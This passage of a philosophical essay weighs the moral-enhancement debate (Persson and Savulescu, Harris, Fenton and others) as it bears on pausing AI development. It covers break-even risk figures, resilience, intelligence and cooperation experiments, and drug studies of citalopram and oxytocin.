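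Harris would add that science might protect people from natural catastrophes, and that a halt would leave them exposed for longer. Persson and Savulescu agree that stopping science would sacrifice some of this protection, but think the dangers science has created are much greater. The figures they cite support this. Volcanic eruptions as large as the one at Toba, in Indonesia, about 75,000 years ago may occur once in 50,000 years, so the chance of one during a ten-year delay is about 0.02%. Even if such an eruption would kill everyone, and science could have prevented it, the halt would need to cut the risk by 0.145 percentage points instead of 0.125. Asteroids large enough to kill a billion people arrive about twice in a million years and add far less. Epidemics and climate change are more serious objections to delay, because they are already killing people.

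The lives at stake may also include those of people not yet born. Persson and Savulescu say that part of the harm of destroying the world is the loss of worthwhile life that might have continued for millennia. If a catastrophe would cost eighty billion present and future lives instead of eight billion, the necessary reduction falls to 0.0125 percentage points. Someone who thinks that people lose nothing by never existing would still count eight billion. Either way, the calculation compares only the number of lives, and Persson and Savulescu say that the quality of lives and the justice of their distribution matter as well as the total.

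### Fenton's dilemma

If a halt is worthwhile only when values improve during it, it matters whether they can improve without the science that has been stopped. Fenton thought that moral enhancement by drugs or genetic changes could not be developed without that science. She described this as a "damned if you do, damned if you don't" bind, because continuing research may give the corrupt minority better weapons, while stopping it would prevent anyone from developing the treatment that was supposed to make people safe. She added that if the present danger is as grave as Persson and Savulescu say, that is a reason to want faster science, since the treatment would come sooner.

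She also did not think stopping was safe. Her example was climate change, which might do irreversible damage before unenhanced scientists, economists and politicians dealt with it.

Persson and Savulescu replied to her complaint about undervalued benefits that their argument relied instead on giving special weight to even very slight risks of major catastrophe, and they tried to justify that weight. In the break-even example, if a person counts everyone's death as ten times worse than the number of deaths would suggest, waiting needs only a tenth of the reduction, 0.0125 percentage points, to break even.

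This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about benefits, but it does not resolve the dilemma. If slight risks of catastrophe deserve special weight, so do the slight risks that come from stopping. If a halt made a climate catastrophe a little more likely, or left people for longer with nuclear weapons and unimproved morals, we would have to count those dangers at ten times their size too.

Rakić (2012), in *The Current Debate*, thought the reply largely successful but noticed that it didn't answer one of Fenton's essential points, that moral enhancement needs scientific progress. He proposed combining cognitive and moral enhancement in what he called "integrated neuro-enhancement". This would stop people from taking cognitive enhancement alone, but scientists would still have to develop the combination before they or anyone else could use it. An AI assistant could combine the two more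 easily by giving moral advice along with its practical help, but an attacker would presumably take the help and ignore the advice.

Persson and Savulescu had addressed this point in their reply to Harris, when they denied wanting to halt the research. In effect, they grant Fenton's premise and choose to continue the research, so they have to accept the danger it brings, at least until it produces something useful.

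Harris objected that waiting delays cures for disease. Gordon and Ragonese add that it also delays moral enhancement, because cognitive enhancement could speed up the research. They describe a "spinning wheel of delays" in which people need moral enhancement to escape a danger, but every practical step towards it has to wait for something else. They present this as an unexplored problem, although Fenton had said much the same more than a decade earlier. Gordon and Ragonese's version makes it clearer why waiting may defeat itself. A person who thinks the risk of cognitive enhancement unacceptable can't consistently accept that risk for a few years in order to end it. They try to avoid this problem by proposing to enhance the researchers first.

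How far a halt on AI defeats itself depends on how values improve. AI might considerably shorten the years of laboratory work that a new drug takes. But Harris credits education, public disapproval and legislation with much of the decline of racism over the past hundred years, and none of these required laboratory work. If values improve mainly in such ways, a halt would slow the improvement only to the extent that AI was helping teachers, campaigners and legislators.

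A halt can therefore be partly self-defeating. Suppose that values would take ten years to improve with AI help and twenty without it. If a halt led to a million deaths a year, waiting for values to improve would lead to twenty million deaths instead of ten million, and the halt would have to cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points to make up for them. Some people would still think it worthwhile. A halt would defeat itself completely only if values could never improve without the AI help it forbids.

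### Flawed people designing the improvement

Whoever designs a programme of moral improvement will need moral improvement too. Persson and Savulescu call this the "bootstrapping problem", and it has two parts. People must care enough about becoming better to pay for the research, and they must then use its results wisely. Persson and Savulescu expect the research to be fairly cheap, so they aren't very worried about whether people will fund it. They are less confident that people will use the results wisely, given what people have done with other technology.

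Alexander Andersson, then a master's student in philosophy at Gothenburg, thought the problem was fatal. In *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, he argued that if the rules are written before anyone is enhanced, they will reflect their authors' moral defects. If enhancement starts before there are rules, an institution still has to supervise it, and unimproved people will run that institution.

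Owen Schaefer replied in the comments that moral education has the same difficulty, since parents and teachers are not saints. The same could be said of the law. In his view, Persson and Savulescu need to claim only that people sometimes fail catastrophically, and people whose judgement is usually reliable can still design a useful programme. Andersson agreed about moral education but thought biomedical treatment carried more risk.

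Schaefer seems right that flawed people can improve things. People who misspell words can still compile a good dictionary, because they check one another's work. But this works only if they make different mistakes. If everyone misspelled the same word in the same way, nobody would correct it. Persson and Savulescu think nearly all human beings favour their own group, which would be a shared mistake. A committee drawn from one country might therefore write that country's interests into its idea of a good person without any member noticing.

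Another commenter on the post imagined how moral enhancement could spread without a central programme. Employers would prefer morally enhanced teachers, doctors and police officers, so ordinary people would take the treatment to get jobs, and would then vote and raise children as better people. Someone replied that employers may want loyalty more than goodness, and that inhumane movements could also pay people to adopt the traits those movements prefer.

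The problem would be more severe with a halt on AI, though these writers do not discuss that case. Someone would have to certify that human values had improved enough to end the halt. If that were a government or company that had kept the strongest models for its own use, it would lose its advantage by ending the halt, and so would have a strong motive to find that people were not yet ready.

### When only one supplier holds back

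The break-even calculation assumed that everyone stops together. AI developers compete with one another, and some publish their models' weights for anyone to run.

A single developer can stop quickly. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, a 2026 essay, reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had switched them off for every customer. But shutting down one company's service doesn't stop people from using a rival's service or model weights they have already downloaded.

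In his essay *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong argues that AI capabilities inevitably spread because the open-source community is strong, researchers advance their careers by publishing, and espionage is hard to prevent. These are good reasons to expect some spread, but they don't show how long it takes, and restraint achieves more when spread is slower. If rivals need six months to match a model that one developer withholds, ten years of restraint by that developer keeps the capability from attackers for only six months.

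Suppose that, because of rivals, restraint removes only a quarter of the risk it targets. That risk must then be four times as large as the necessary gain of 0.125 percentage points, or 0.5 points. The table gives the same calculation for longer waits, again using the invented figure of a million lives a year. The last row allows twenty years for each of the three periods that Harris described.

| Length of delay | Lives lost | Cut in risk needed | Full risk at stake if restraint removes a quarter of it |
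|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 million | 0.125 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 years | 20 million | 0.25 points | 1 point |
| 60 years | 60 million | 0.75 points | 3 points |

A developer's market share is a poor guide to how much risk it can remove by closing. If a company with a quarter of all users closed, it would not remove a quarter of the danger, because the attackers among its customers could switch to another developer's AI.

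The vaccine researcher can go elsewhere too, so rivals also reduce the harm done by restraint. If rivals saved half of the ten million lives in the first row, the full risk at stake would need to be 0.25 points instead of 0.5. But she may find it harder to switch than the attacker does. Her laboratory may allow only approved software and take months to approve a replacement, while he can use whatever he finds. In that case, restraint by one careful company would hurt honest users more than dishonest ones.

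Restraint might also change what rivals do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) warns that people who slow down to think are less likely to win the race against those who keep chasing fast breakthroughs. But it argues that if the United States slowed its technology and China did not, the disadvantage would probably be small compared with the benefit of slower progress worldwide. One reason it gives is that the United States tends to set the pace in military technology, so other countries would feel less pressure to keep up. This is plausible when the leader is far ahead, but a rival only a few months behind might speed up to try to overtake it.

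### Choosing the order of developments

A society can also try to control the order in which technologies arrive, without stopping any of them for long. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whom the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, called this "differential intellectual progress". It means prioritizing work that reduces risk over work that increases it. In AI, safety research should outpace capability research.

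Persson and Savulescu want something similar for science in general. They would give up weapons research first, and they doubt that it is worth trying to extend human life beyond about 120 years, since doing so might worsen overpopulation and inequality. They would put moral bioenhancement ahead of all other kinds of bioenhancement. Here, waiting means setting priorities for research budgets. This doesn't entirely avoid the harm of delay, since some of the people who would have lived longer might reasonably complain.

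In one essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so fast that they were about to build general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have missed centuries of learning about how to govern themselves. So a society should care how wise it is when it reaches a given level of technology, not only how fast it is becoming wiser. The Center is less sure that slower growth would help. Growth may promote trade and democracy, but it also lets more countries afford dangerous weapons.

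It is often hard to tell which work reduces risk. The essay notes that education, for example, speeds up both technology and wisdom. It is also unclear whether a dual-use method, such as one for growing a virus that is hard to culture, should come early or late. Choosing which technologies to develop first works best when the protective ones have few harmful uses, as with better masks or tools that repair software without revealing how to attack it.

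Leong proposes a more ambitious order for AI. Some developers hope for an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. Leong would rather they aimed for a "wisdom explosion", in which people and AI systems together become wiser and use that wisdom to become wiser still. He expects reckless and malicious people to be less interested in it, and thinks it might not need very powerful models.

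Leong's proposal depends on what counts as wisdom. He deliberately uses a broad definition, and his example is a coalition of safety groups that plans, cooperates and persuades people wisely. A terrorist group could also use help with planning and cooperation. If wisdom instead means good judgement about what to aim for, the help is safer but much harder to produce. Leong accepts that intelligence is easier to train because developers can use problems with known answers, and few moral problems have an answer everyone agrees on.

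### Resilience

A vaccine that exists before an attack protects people whichever AI model the attacker used, and even if nobody's morals have improved. These are the main attractions of resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want resilience to become central to managing AI risk. They favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is only one. They call resilience "the most neglected component today". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* discusses proposals for improving resilience without government restrictions on what companies release, and why governments have been reluctant to pay for them.

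*AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". Kapoor and colleagues still called resilience neglected several weeks later, and a commitment takes time to turn into working defences. Meanwhile, according to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), AI is becoming part of the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

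People disagree about whether there is enough time. Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI transforms society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they regard as transformative but still "normal" technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their views that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can sufficiently reduce the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them.

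Slow adoption would not necessarily help defenders. A hospital has to find the money for a new security tool, test it and train its staff, while an attacker can try a new model the day it comes out. If institutions adopt AI more slowly than attackers do, the gap between them could widen even while AI's effect on the economy remains modest. Attackers who need materials or equipment face delays too, so the gap is probably wider for attacks on software than for epidemics.

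Resilience would also be of little use after Ultimate Harm, since nobody would be left to recover. Against such an attack, a defence has to work before the damage spreads, for example by detecting an outbreak while it is still in one city. A short period of restraint could help here, even if only one developer observes it. Six months is far too short for people's morals to improve, but in that time a hospital could repair much of its software.

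## Whether people can become more capable without becoming better

If becoming more capable always made people morally better, nobody would need to wait for their values to improve first. Persson and Savulescu think it doesn't. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, reply that we can't properly aim at one kind of improvement without the other. Harris goes further and holds that clearer thinking is the main way people come to act better.

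### Wisdom and emotion

Carter and Gordon, two philosophers at Edinburgh, think cognitive enhancement aims at a flourishing mind, whereas Persson and Savulescu treat it as a way of getting more knowledge. Carter and Gordon argue that a mind can hold a great deal of knowledge without flourishing. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he knows more facts than most people but can no longer make sensible everyday decisions or follow a conversation.

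Derek lacks wisdom, which many philosophers regard as the highest cognitive good. Carter and Gordon argue that it is a moral good too. Nobody can live well without knowing how to, and most writers on the subject think that a wicked person can't be wise. So anyone who wants to improve minds in the full sense has to make them wiser, and therefore morally better.

Conversely, they argue that a treatment that improved feelings without improving judgement would make little sense, because the moral feelings Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen, such as gratitude, guilt and justified anger, involve judgements. A man who is angry with his brother believes that his brother has wronged him, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that the anger *is* that judgement. If the brother did nothing wrong, the man needs to learn the facts.

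In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas answered a similar argument from Harris. He pointed out that an emotion may contain a belief, or come from one, and still respond to direct treatment. A night's sleep, for example, can calm a father who was shouting about spilled milk at midnight, even though he hasn't changed his mind about who spilled it.

A bigger difficulty is that Carter and Gordon's argument is about aims, while Persson and Savulescu are worried about what people have the power to do. If good driving includes consideration for pedestrians, nobody can become a better driver without becoming more considerate, but an inconsiderate man can still buy a faster car. Similarly, a drug or a machine that helps someone design a weapon may not count as full cognitive enhancement on Carter and Gordon's definition, but the weapon is just as dangerous.

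Carter and Gordon would probably accept much of this. They don't claim that cognitive enhancement is enough to make a person good, and they agree that people should be careful about purely intellectual advances. They advise dropping the labels "cognitive" and "moral" and asking whether any proposed enhancement will encourage people to treat each other better or worse, and whether it makes destructive technology more likely.

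### Harris on better reasoning

Racism is Harris's main example of bad conduct that better thinking can correct. He doubts that an aversion to a racial group is a brute reaction like a fear of spiders. It usually comes with factual claims, such as that the group is dangerous, and education can show those claims are false.

Persson and Savulescu cited research suggesting that people automatically register the race of everyone they meet. Harris replied that if everyone does this and only a minority are virulent racists, the tendency can't be very powerful. He also thought that actions matter more than beliefs, and that people should recognise their prejudices, learn to be ashamed of them and avoid acting on them. He expected better thinking to help with this.

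Another of Harris's reasons for putting reasoning first is that sympathy is a poor guide to who needs help. In Harris and Savulescu's *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (2015), the transcript of a public debate in Belgrade, Harris worried that a drug for empathy would make him rush to someone who fell down in front of him and forget people in greater need whom he couldn't see. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he added that being good means choosing what is best on the basis of evidence and argument, and that being well motivated is not enough. Persson and Savulescu agree that sympathy often goes to the wrong people and that moral action needs sound judgement, but they and Harris disagree about whether it needs anything else.

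### Knowing what is right and not doing it

People often fail to do what they know they should. Philosophers call this weakness of will, and Persson and Savulescu use it as their main reply to Harris. Someone may spend money on himself even though he is convinced he ought to give it to the global poor. More information won't help him, because he already has the right belief. Persson and Savulescu think he needs stronger motivation, such as more sympathy.

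Harris had already conceded much of this. He wrote that we are "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should, and that ethical expertise means being better at knowing the good, not at doing it. In his later book, he seems less concerned about the gap between knowing and doing. Persson and Savulescu quote him as saying that if he feels little sympathy for the poor, "I just have to know what's right". He compares overcoming weakness of will to "stiffening the sinews". They reply that this can only mean becoming more strongly motivated, which they call moral enhancement.

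This is a good reply, but Persson and Savulescu are too quick to assume that cognitive enhancement can't help a weak will. In Belgrade, Savulescu described Ritalin as partly a moral enhancer because it helps impulsive children do what they know is right. Harris agreed that it helps them, and called it a powerful cognitive enhancer. Both were describing the same improvement in self-control, which seems to count as both moral and cognitive enhancement. At least some weakness of will may therefore respond to treatments that improve thinking.

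Self-control helps people carry out bad plans as well as good ones. For example, a thief who can resist boasting about his thefts is harder to catch.

### A fraudster, a collector and a landlord

A gifted fraudster who runs a fake children's charity can understand his donors very well, including how they would feel if they found out. He isn't weak-willed, because he never intended to be honest, and he may be unusually patient. If he became cleverer, he would probably steal more. Harris could say that he reasons badly, since he doesn't treat his victims' losses as reasons to stop, but higher intelligence of the usual kind wouldn't necessarily correct that. Carter and Gordon could rightly say that he isn't wise, but he would still be defrauding his donors.

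The fraudster comes closer to another kind of person Persson and Savulescu describe, someone at the psychopathic end of the spectrum who knows that he ought to help others but feels no sympathy for them. They think such people need moral enhancement even more than the weak-willed do. The fraudster is the clearest evidence that a person can be capable without being good.

Now suppose a kind woman believes everything the fraudster tells her and collects money for him from her neighbours. More sympathy would make her try harder to collect it. She needs to become more suspicious, or at least learn how to check whether a charity exists. Harris is right about her, and so are Carter and Gordon, because she can't do much good with her kindness until her judgement improves.

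Imagine a landlord who refuses tenants from a certain ethnic group because he thinks they don't pay their rent. He then sees and accepts figures showing that they pay as reliably as anyone else. If the false belief was the whole problem, he will now let the flat fairly. But he may still feel uneasy when a family from that group comes to see it, and find that he prefers the next applicant. Persson and Savulescu think that realising racism is false does not remove every xenophobic reaction. They suspect that anti-racism is often a façade that breaks down when resources become scarce, and they cite the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

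Harris has a reasonable answer, which is that the landlord can know about his unease and still let the flat fairly, particularly if the law requires it. Whether he does depends on how much he cares about being fair. Learning the facts has removed his excuse, and for many people that may be enough to make them act fairly.

### Intelligence and cooperation

Examples like these show what is possible, but not whether more intelligent people usually behave better. Economists have studied part of this question with games played for money. For *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos recruited students at the University of Warwick and measured their intelligence with Raven's test, a set of abstract puzzles. Two days later the students came back to play in groups that the researchers had sorted by score without telling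 them. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 people took part.

The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each chose to cooperate or defect. Each got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, he got 50 and his partner got 12. A player who defected on a cooperating partner therefore gained 2 points in that round. If the partner then stopped cooperating, the defector got 23 points less in every later round than if both had kept cooperating. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another, so a pair could expect three more rounds.

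In the first few games the two groups cooperated about equally often. By the end, the higher-scoring group cooperated 80% to 90% of the time and the lower-scoring group about 40%. In mixed groups, cooperation rose over time among lower-scoring students too. The cooperation rate was about 14% lower in the lower-scoring groups than in mixed groups, but not significantly higher in the higher-scoring groups. How often the less intelligent students cooperated therefore depended a great deal on whom they played with.

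This is a large effect, but it doesn't seem to come from better morals. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, both groups cooperated little in all but one session. The more intelligent students cooperated when the game was more likely to continue, and they were at least as ready as the others to punish a partner who defected.

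Students in the groups with lower intelligence scores were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, giving up larger gains later for 2 points now. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it. This looks rather like weakness of will. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, also increased cooperation, but its effect wore off. The experiment therefore gives Harris some support, because people who think better may be better at keeping to a course they have chosen, at least when doing so benefits them.

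The experiment gives him less support on how they treat everyone else, because nobody outside the pair could get hurt. Two companies that secretly agree to keep their prices high are also cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and their customers pay more as a result. A gang is more dangerous when its members resist the temptation to betray each other. The experiment also sorted people by the intelligence they already had, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone made them more intelligent.

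Some evidence links higher IQ to generosity even when people don't expect to deal with each other again. Proto and colleagues describe an earlier trust game, played only once, in which people with higher IQs sent more money to their partners. As receivers, they also returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones.

Cooperation may also suffer when people know that their abilities differ. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players put less trust in partners of lower intelligence. If something similar happened with AI, people with a powerful model might become less willing to rely on people without one.

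### Rising IQ scores and falling violence

History might seem to offer evidence on a larger scale. In the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, the science writer Ronald Bailey notes that Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002. International conflicts fell from an average of six a year in the 1950s to less than one a year after 2000. Over a much longer period, England's murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6.

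These are correlations, and many other things changed at the same time. States became stronger, people became richer, and nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous. Murder declined over seven centuries, most of them before IQ tests existed. The Second World War, the deadliest in history, took place while American scores were rising. Bailey's figures stop around 2010, before the wars in Syria and Ukraine.

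Bailey concludes only that higher average intelligence doesn't inevitably bring more violence, and his figures support that. But rising intelligence scores and fewer wars don't show that intelligence makes people peaceful. Savulescu told the audience in Belgrade that empathy among American college students had been declining for thirty years, and the same reasoning would take rising scores and falling empathy as proof that intelligence makes people cold, which doesn't follow either.

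### Whether cleverer people would make the world safer

A recent online debate is about human intelligence amplification (HIA), which means raising people's intelligence substantially, perhaps by 30 to 50 IQ points, most likely by genetic methods. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) argues that HIA would reduce the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity. He says that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks, and that even values depend on understanding. He also argues that if making people less intelligent wouldn't make the world safer, making them more intelligent probably would, because it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest one.

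His most interesting argument starts from the same premise as Persson and Savulescu's, that doing harm is easier than doing good, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but performing an operation that helps takes a great deal of knowledge. If doing good takes more thought, extra brainpower should give more help to people trying to do good than to people trying to do harm. This is plausible for harms that are already easy, but less so for harms that are difficult now, such as creating a new virus, where a little more brainpower may be just what the attacker lacks.

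The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects the arguments on the other side. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength would do serious damage unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Raising IQ may be like giving the child only the strength, to the extent that wisdom is independent of IQ. The post also suggests that the time people need to think about what they care about, and the slow work of persuading them, hold back better values more than a shortage of ideas does.

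One reader added that almost none of the people with an IQ above 145, whom he estimated at about eleven million, were trying to reduce the danger from AI. He lowered the estimate after another commenter objected to his method, but his point doesn't depend on the exact number. It assumes that a wise person with a high IQ would work on AI risk, and plenty of sensible doctors and engineers would disagree.

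tsvibt accepts that very clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this is harder when a danger is concrete and close. The sequel answers the point about coincidence by suggesting that society may have adapted to people as they are now, so that any fast change would weaken its ability to control dangerous technology. By March 2026, in *New cause area*, the case for amplification came with the admission "I'm not sure". That seems reasonable, since the two sides mostly disagree about how much wisdom comes with intelligence, and people who score well on puzzles may or may not have it.

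### Help that teaches and help that delivers

Carter and Gordon wrote about biomedical enhancement, but one of their examples fits AI closely. Matilda knows a lot of science and wants people to accept her. She asks a popular newspaper columnist how to live well, gets a long list of detailed advice, and follows it without wondering why any of it is true. Carter and Gordon say she now knows how to live well but still has a defective cognitive life, because she understands so little of what she is doing.

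An AI model can do for anyone what the columnist did for Matilda, and on many more subjects. A list of advice fails when something happens that it didn't cover, but a user can ask the model again, so she may go for years without having to understand anything. A student who takes a stimulant still has to study, whereas someone who asks AI for a finished report doesn't. Carter and Gordon's argument offers little reassurance about such help, because it depends on people becoming wiser as their minds improve, and the user's mind may not improve at all.

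Having AI teach people instead of doing things for them would make some difference to the fraudster. If he wants false accounts for his charity, a model that writes them can save him months, while one that only teaches accounting leaves him with the work, and he might be tempted to give up. But if he perseveres, he will keep the skill even after the provider cuts off his access. Carter and Gordon themselves doubt that understanding is a moral good in its own right, and a good understanding of accounting needn't make anyone honest.

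The kind collector could benefit from either sort of help. She might ask a model whether the charity is genuine, get the right answer and stop collecting. That would protect her neighbours' money, but she would be as credulous as before and might believe the next person who telephones. If the model taught her how to check a charity's registration and accounts, she would be harder to fool even when she suspected nothing and so didn't think to ask. She would also depend less on the model, which matters if the fraudster puts his own chatbot on the charity's website.

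A model could also choose the landlord's tenants for him without considering their ethnic group, directly or indirectly. If he accepted its choices, he would treat people fairly while feeling just as he did before. Harris, who cares most about how racists behave, might be satisfied. But the landlord's values wouldn't have improved, since he could go back to his old habits as soon as he stopped using the model.

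AI can help people act better without making them better people, but only if they want the help and take it. A fraudster won't ask AI whether he should steal from his donors. AI makes people like him more capable without improving their values, which is the combination that worries Persson and Savulescu.

AI may also make ordinary people behave worse without changing their values. Harris quotes George Bernard Shaw's definition of virtue as "insufficient temptation". An employee who would never spend a weekend forging receipts for his expenses might do it if a model could produce them in ten seconds. Perhaps he was never very honest about expenses, but the effort used to stop him. Saving effort can also help people do the good they have been putting off, such as writing a letter for a neighbour who faces eviction, which a model could draft.

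Experiments could test which effect is larger, including experiments on how AI affects its users' morals. A useful experiment would give some people an AI tutor and others an AI that does the work for them, then compare how the two groups treated other people after they stopped using the AI.

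## Whether human values can be improved, and how fast

Testing whether an AI tutor leads people to treat others better requires a definition of "better." Writers on moral enhancement have proposed at least four, and the same drug can improve a person by one definition and make her worse by another.

### Four accounts of improvement

*The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) gives the most specific account of what counts as improving someone's values. Persson and Savulescu think morality rests on altruism, which is wanting things to go well for others for their own sake, and on a sense of justice, which is wanting to do what is fair. A moral enhancement strengthens one or both. Learning a skill doesn't count. Someone who learns to swim can rescue more people from drowning, but that doesn't make her a better person. Fear of punishment doesn't count either, because it changes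 what people do without changing what they care about. On this account, an AI model that helps a doctor save more patients makes her more capable but doesn't improve her values.

Persson and Savulescu don't try to settle what justice is, so *On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism* takes a stronger sense of justice to mean a stronger desire to do what one already regards as just. A treatment that strengthened this desire would make a man more dangerous if he thought a city deserved to die for its government's crimes. Persson and Savulescu accept that people need moral reasoning to work out what justice requires and how far their altruism should reach, so on their own view the treatment works properly only on people who reason well.

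Douglas's test is whether a person's motives, taken together, are better. It is broader because it does not specify which motives are good. Harris puts reasoning first and would ask whether people have become better at working out what to do.

On a fourth account, people improve only by living up more closely to their own principles. If a woman believes she should give away 10% of her income but gives 2%, she improves by giving more. We can measure the change without agreeing with her about charity, which makes this account attractive to people who design AI advisers. But on this account, a half-hearted fanatic also improves when he becomes wholehearted. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, points out that terrorists often believe firmly in their duty, and that a suicide bomber can be altruistic in giving up his life for a cause.

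The accounts differ in the ultimatum game, which researchers use to study fairness. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, such as £10, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Refusing an offer of £2 costs her £2 and him £8, yet people typically refuse offers below about 30% of the total. In *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, Siegel and Crockett (2013) report that volunteers who had taken citalopram, a common antidepressant, refused unfair offers less often. The drug did not change their opinion of whether the offers were fair.

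A woman who accepts the £2 has improved if altruism is what matters, because she spares the other player a loss, but she has got worse if justice is what matters, because she lets his unfair offer go unpunished. If she believes in standing up to unfair treatment, she has also become worse at following her own principles. Whether she is reasoning better depends on why she accepted, which we can't tell from the game.

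More than a decade into the debate over moral bioenhancement, Kudlek found virtually no consensus about any aspect of it. One proposal she describes tries to avoid this problem by targeting a higher-order ability, such as knowing when empathy is appropriate and being able to suppress it when it isn't. This ability is a more sensible target than empathy itself, but it is much harder to improve with a drug.

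Reducing the risk of an engineered epidemic doesn't require a complete theory of virtue, because an attacker who gives up his plan has become safer, whatever he now thinks about unfair offers. It is therefore useful to ask whether each method could produce such a change, in whom, and for how long.

### Citalopram

Citalopram raises the activity of serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. Molly Crockett and colleagues tested its effect on moral judgement in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010). Healthy volunteers (24, according to a summary from the medical publisher NEJM) took citalopram, a placebo and the comparison drug atomoxetine on separate occasions. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew at the time which one was being taken.

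The volunteers then judged dilemmas about killing one person to save several. Some resembled a well-known case in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody flips a switch to send it towards one worker instead. Others resembled a second version, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path.

People taking citalopram were more likely to think it wrong to kill one person to save others, but only in cases like the footbridge, where the harm is vivid and close. The effect came almost entirely from volunteers who had scored high on a test of empathy.

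Harris and his co-author Sarah Chan called serotonin a "moral de-enhancer" because they thought it let emotion overrule judgement and turned people against the choice that saves the most lives. Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, answered that if raising serotonin makes people morally worse, the obvious remedy is to lower it. Serotonin levels already differ from person to person, and they did not evolve to make people moral, so it would be surprising if everyone's present level happened to be the best one.

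This is a good reply to anyone who objects to such drugs on principle. But a doctor can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower a patient's serotonin, and there may be no single right level. A passenger tackling a bomber needs to be less reluctant to hurt people than a policeman questioning a suspect, and the same person might face both situations in one week.

People's answers to hypothetical trolley problems are weak evidence of how they would act. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) studied choices involving real pain and money. They gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or a single 30 mg dose of citalopram. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The shocks would go to the volunteer in some choices and to an anonymous stranger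 in others. At the end, a computer picked one of the choices and the researchers carried it out.

Volunteers on the placebo required about 44p to accept a shock to the stranger and about 35p to accept one themselves. Those on citalopram required 73p and 60p. Over the whole experiment, people on the drug chose to give the stranger 35 fewer shocks than those on the placebo.

That is a substantial effect, but citalopram raised the price volunteers put on their own pain by about as much as the price they put on a stranger's. It seems to have made them more averse to harm of any kind, without making them care more about other people relative to themselves. In a second experiment, with 86 volunteers, levodopa, which raises levels of dopamine, another chemical messenger, had a slight effect in the wrong direction. Volunteers who took it no longer put a significantly higher price on a stranger's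 pain than on their own.

Crockett and colleagues had people make their choices when the drugs were at their peak, so the experiment doesn't show how they behaved the next day. Siegel and Crockett describe a longer study, in which people acted less selfishly in a version of the prisoner's dilemma after two weeks on citalopram. Many patients take such antidepressants for years, so a large and lasting effect on character should be fairly easy to find if one existed.

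### Oxytocin

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding, once looked more promising. In 2005 a team that included the Zurich economist Ernst Fehr reported that men who inhaled it from a nasal spray trusted a stranger with more money. By 2015, six studies had failed to replicate this finding. In *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022) examined the field's most influential papers. They reported that the 2005 article had become the most cited ever published on the hormone, and concluded that the evidence for oxytocin as a "social" hormone is weak.

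One of their examples shows how a weak result can survive. In a famous experiment, 30 people tried to identify emotions from photographs of eyes. They got about 27 out of 36 right after oxytocin and about 26 after a placebo. A later study of 80 people found no overall effect, but its summary highlighted a slight advantage that appeared in the first session but not the second. Leng and colleagues suspect that researchers are reluctant to contradict highly cited work.

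Fehr and others then ran a much larger test, reported in *Oxytocin and Trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020). They gave 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp either oxytocin or a placebo and found no general effect on trust. Oxytocin did seem to increase trust among men who were not very trusting to begin with and had not met the other players beforehand. The researchers had not predicted this and advised caution.

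The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* describes an August 2026 study of 359 men who had scored low on a trust questionnaire. Those given oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money to a stranger than those given a placebo.

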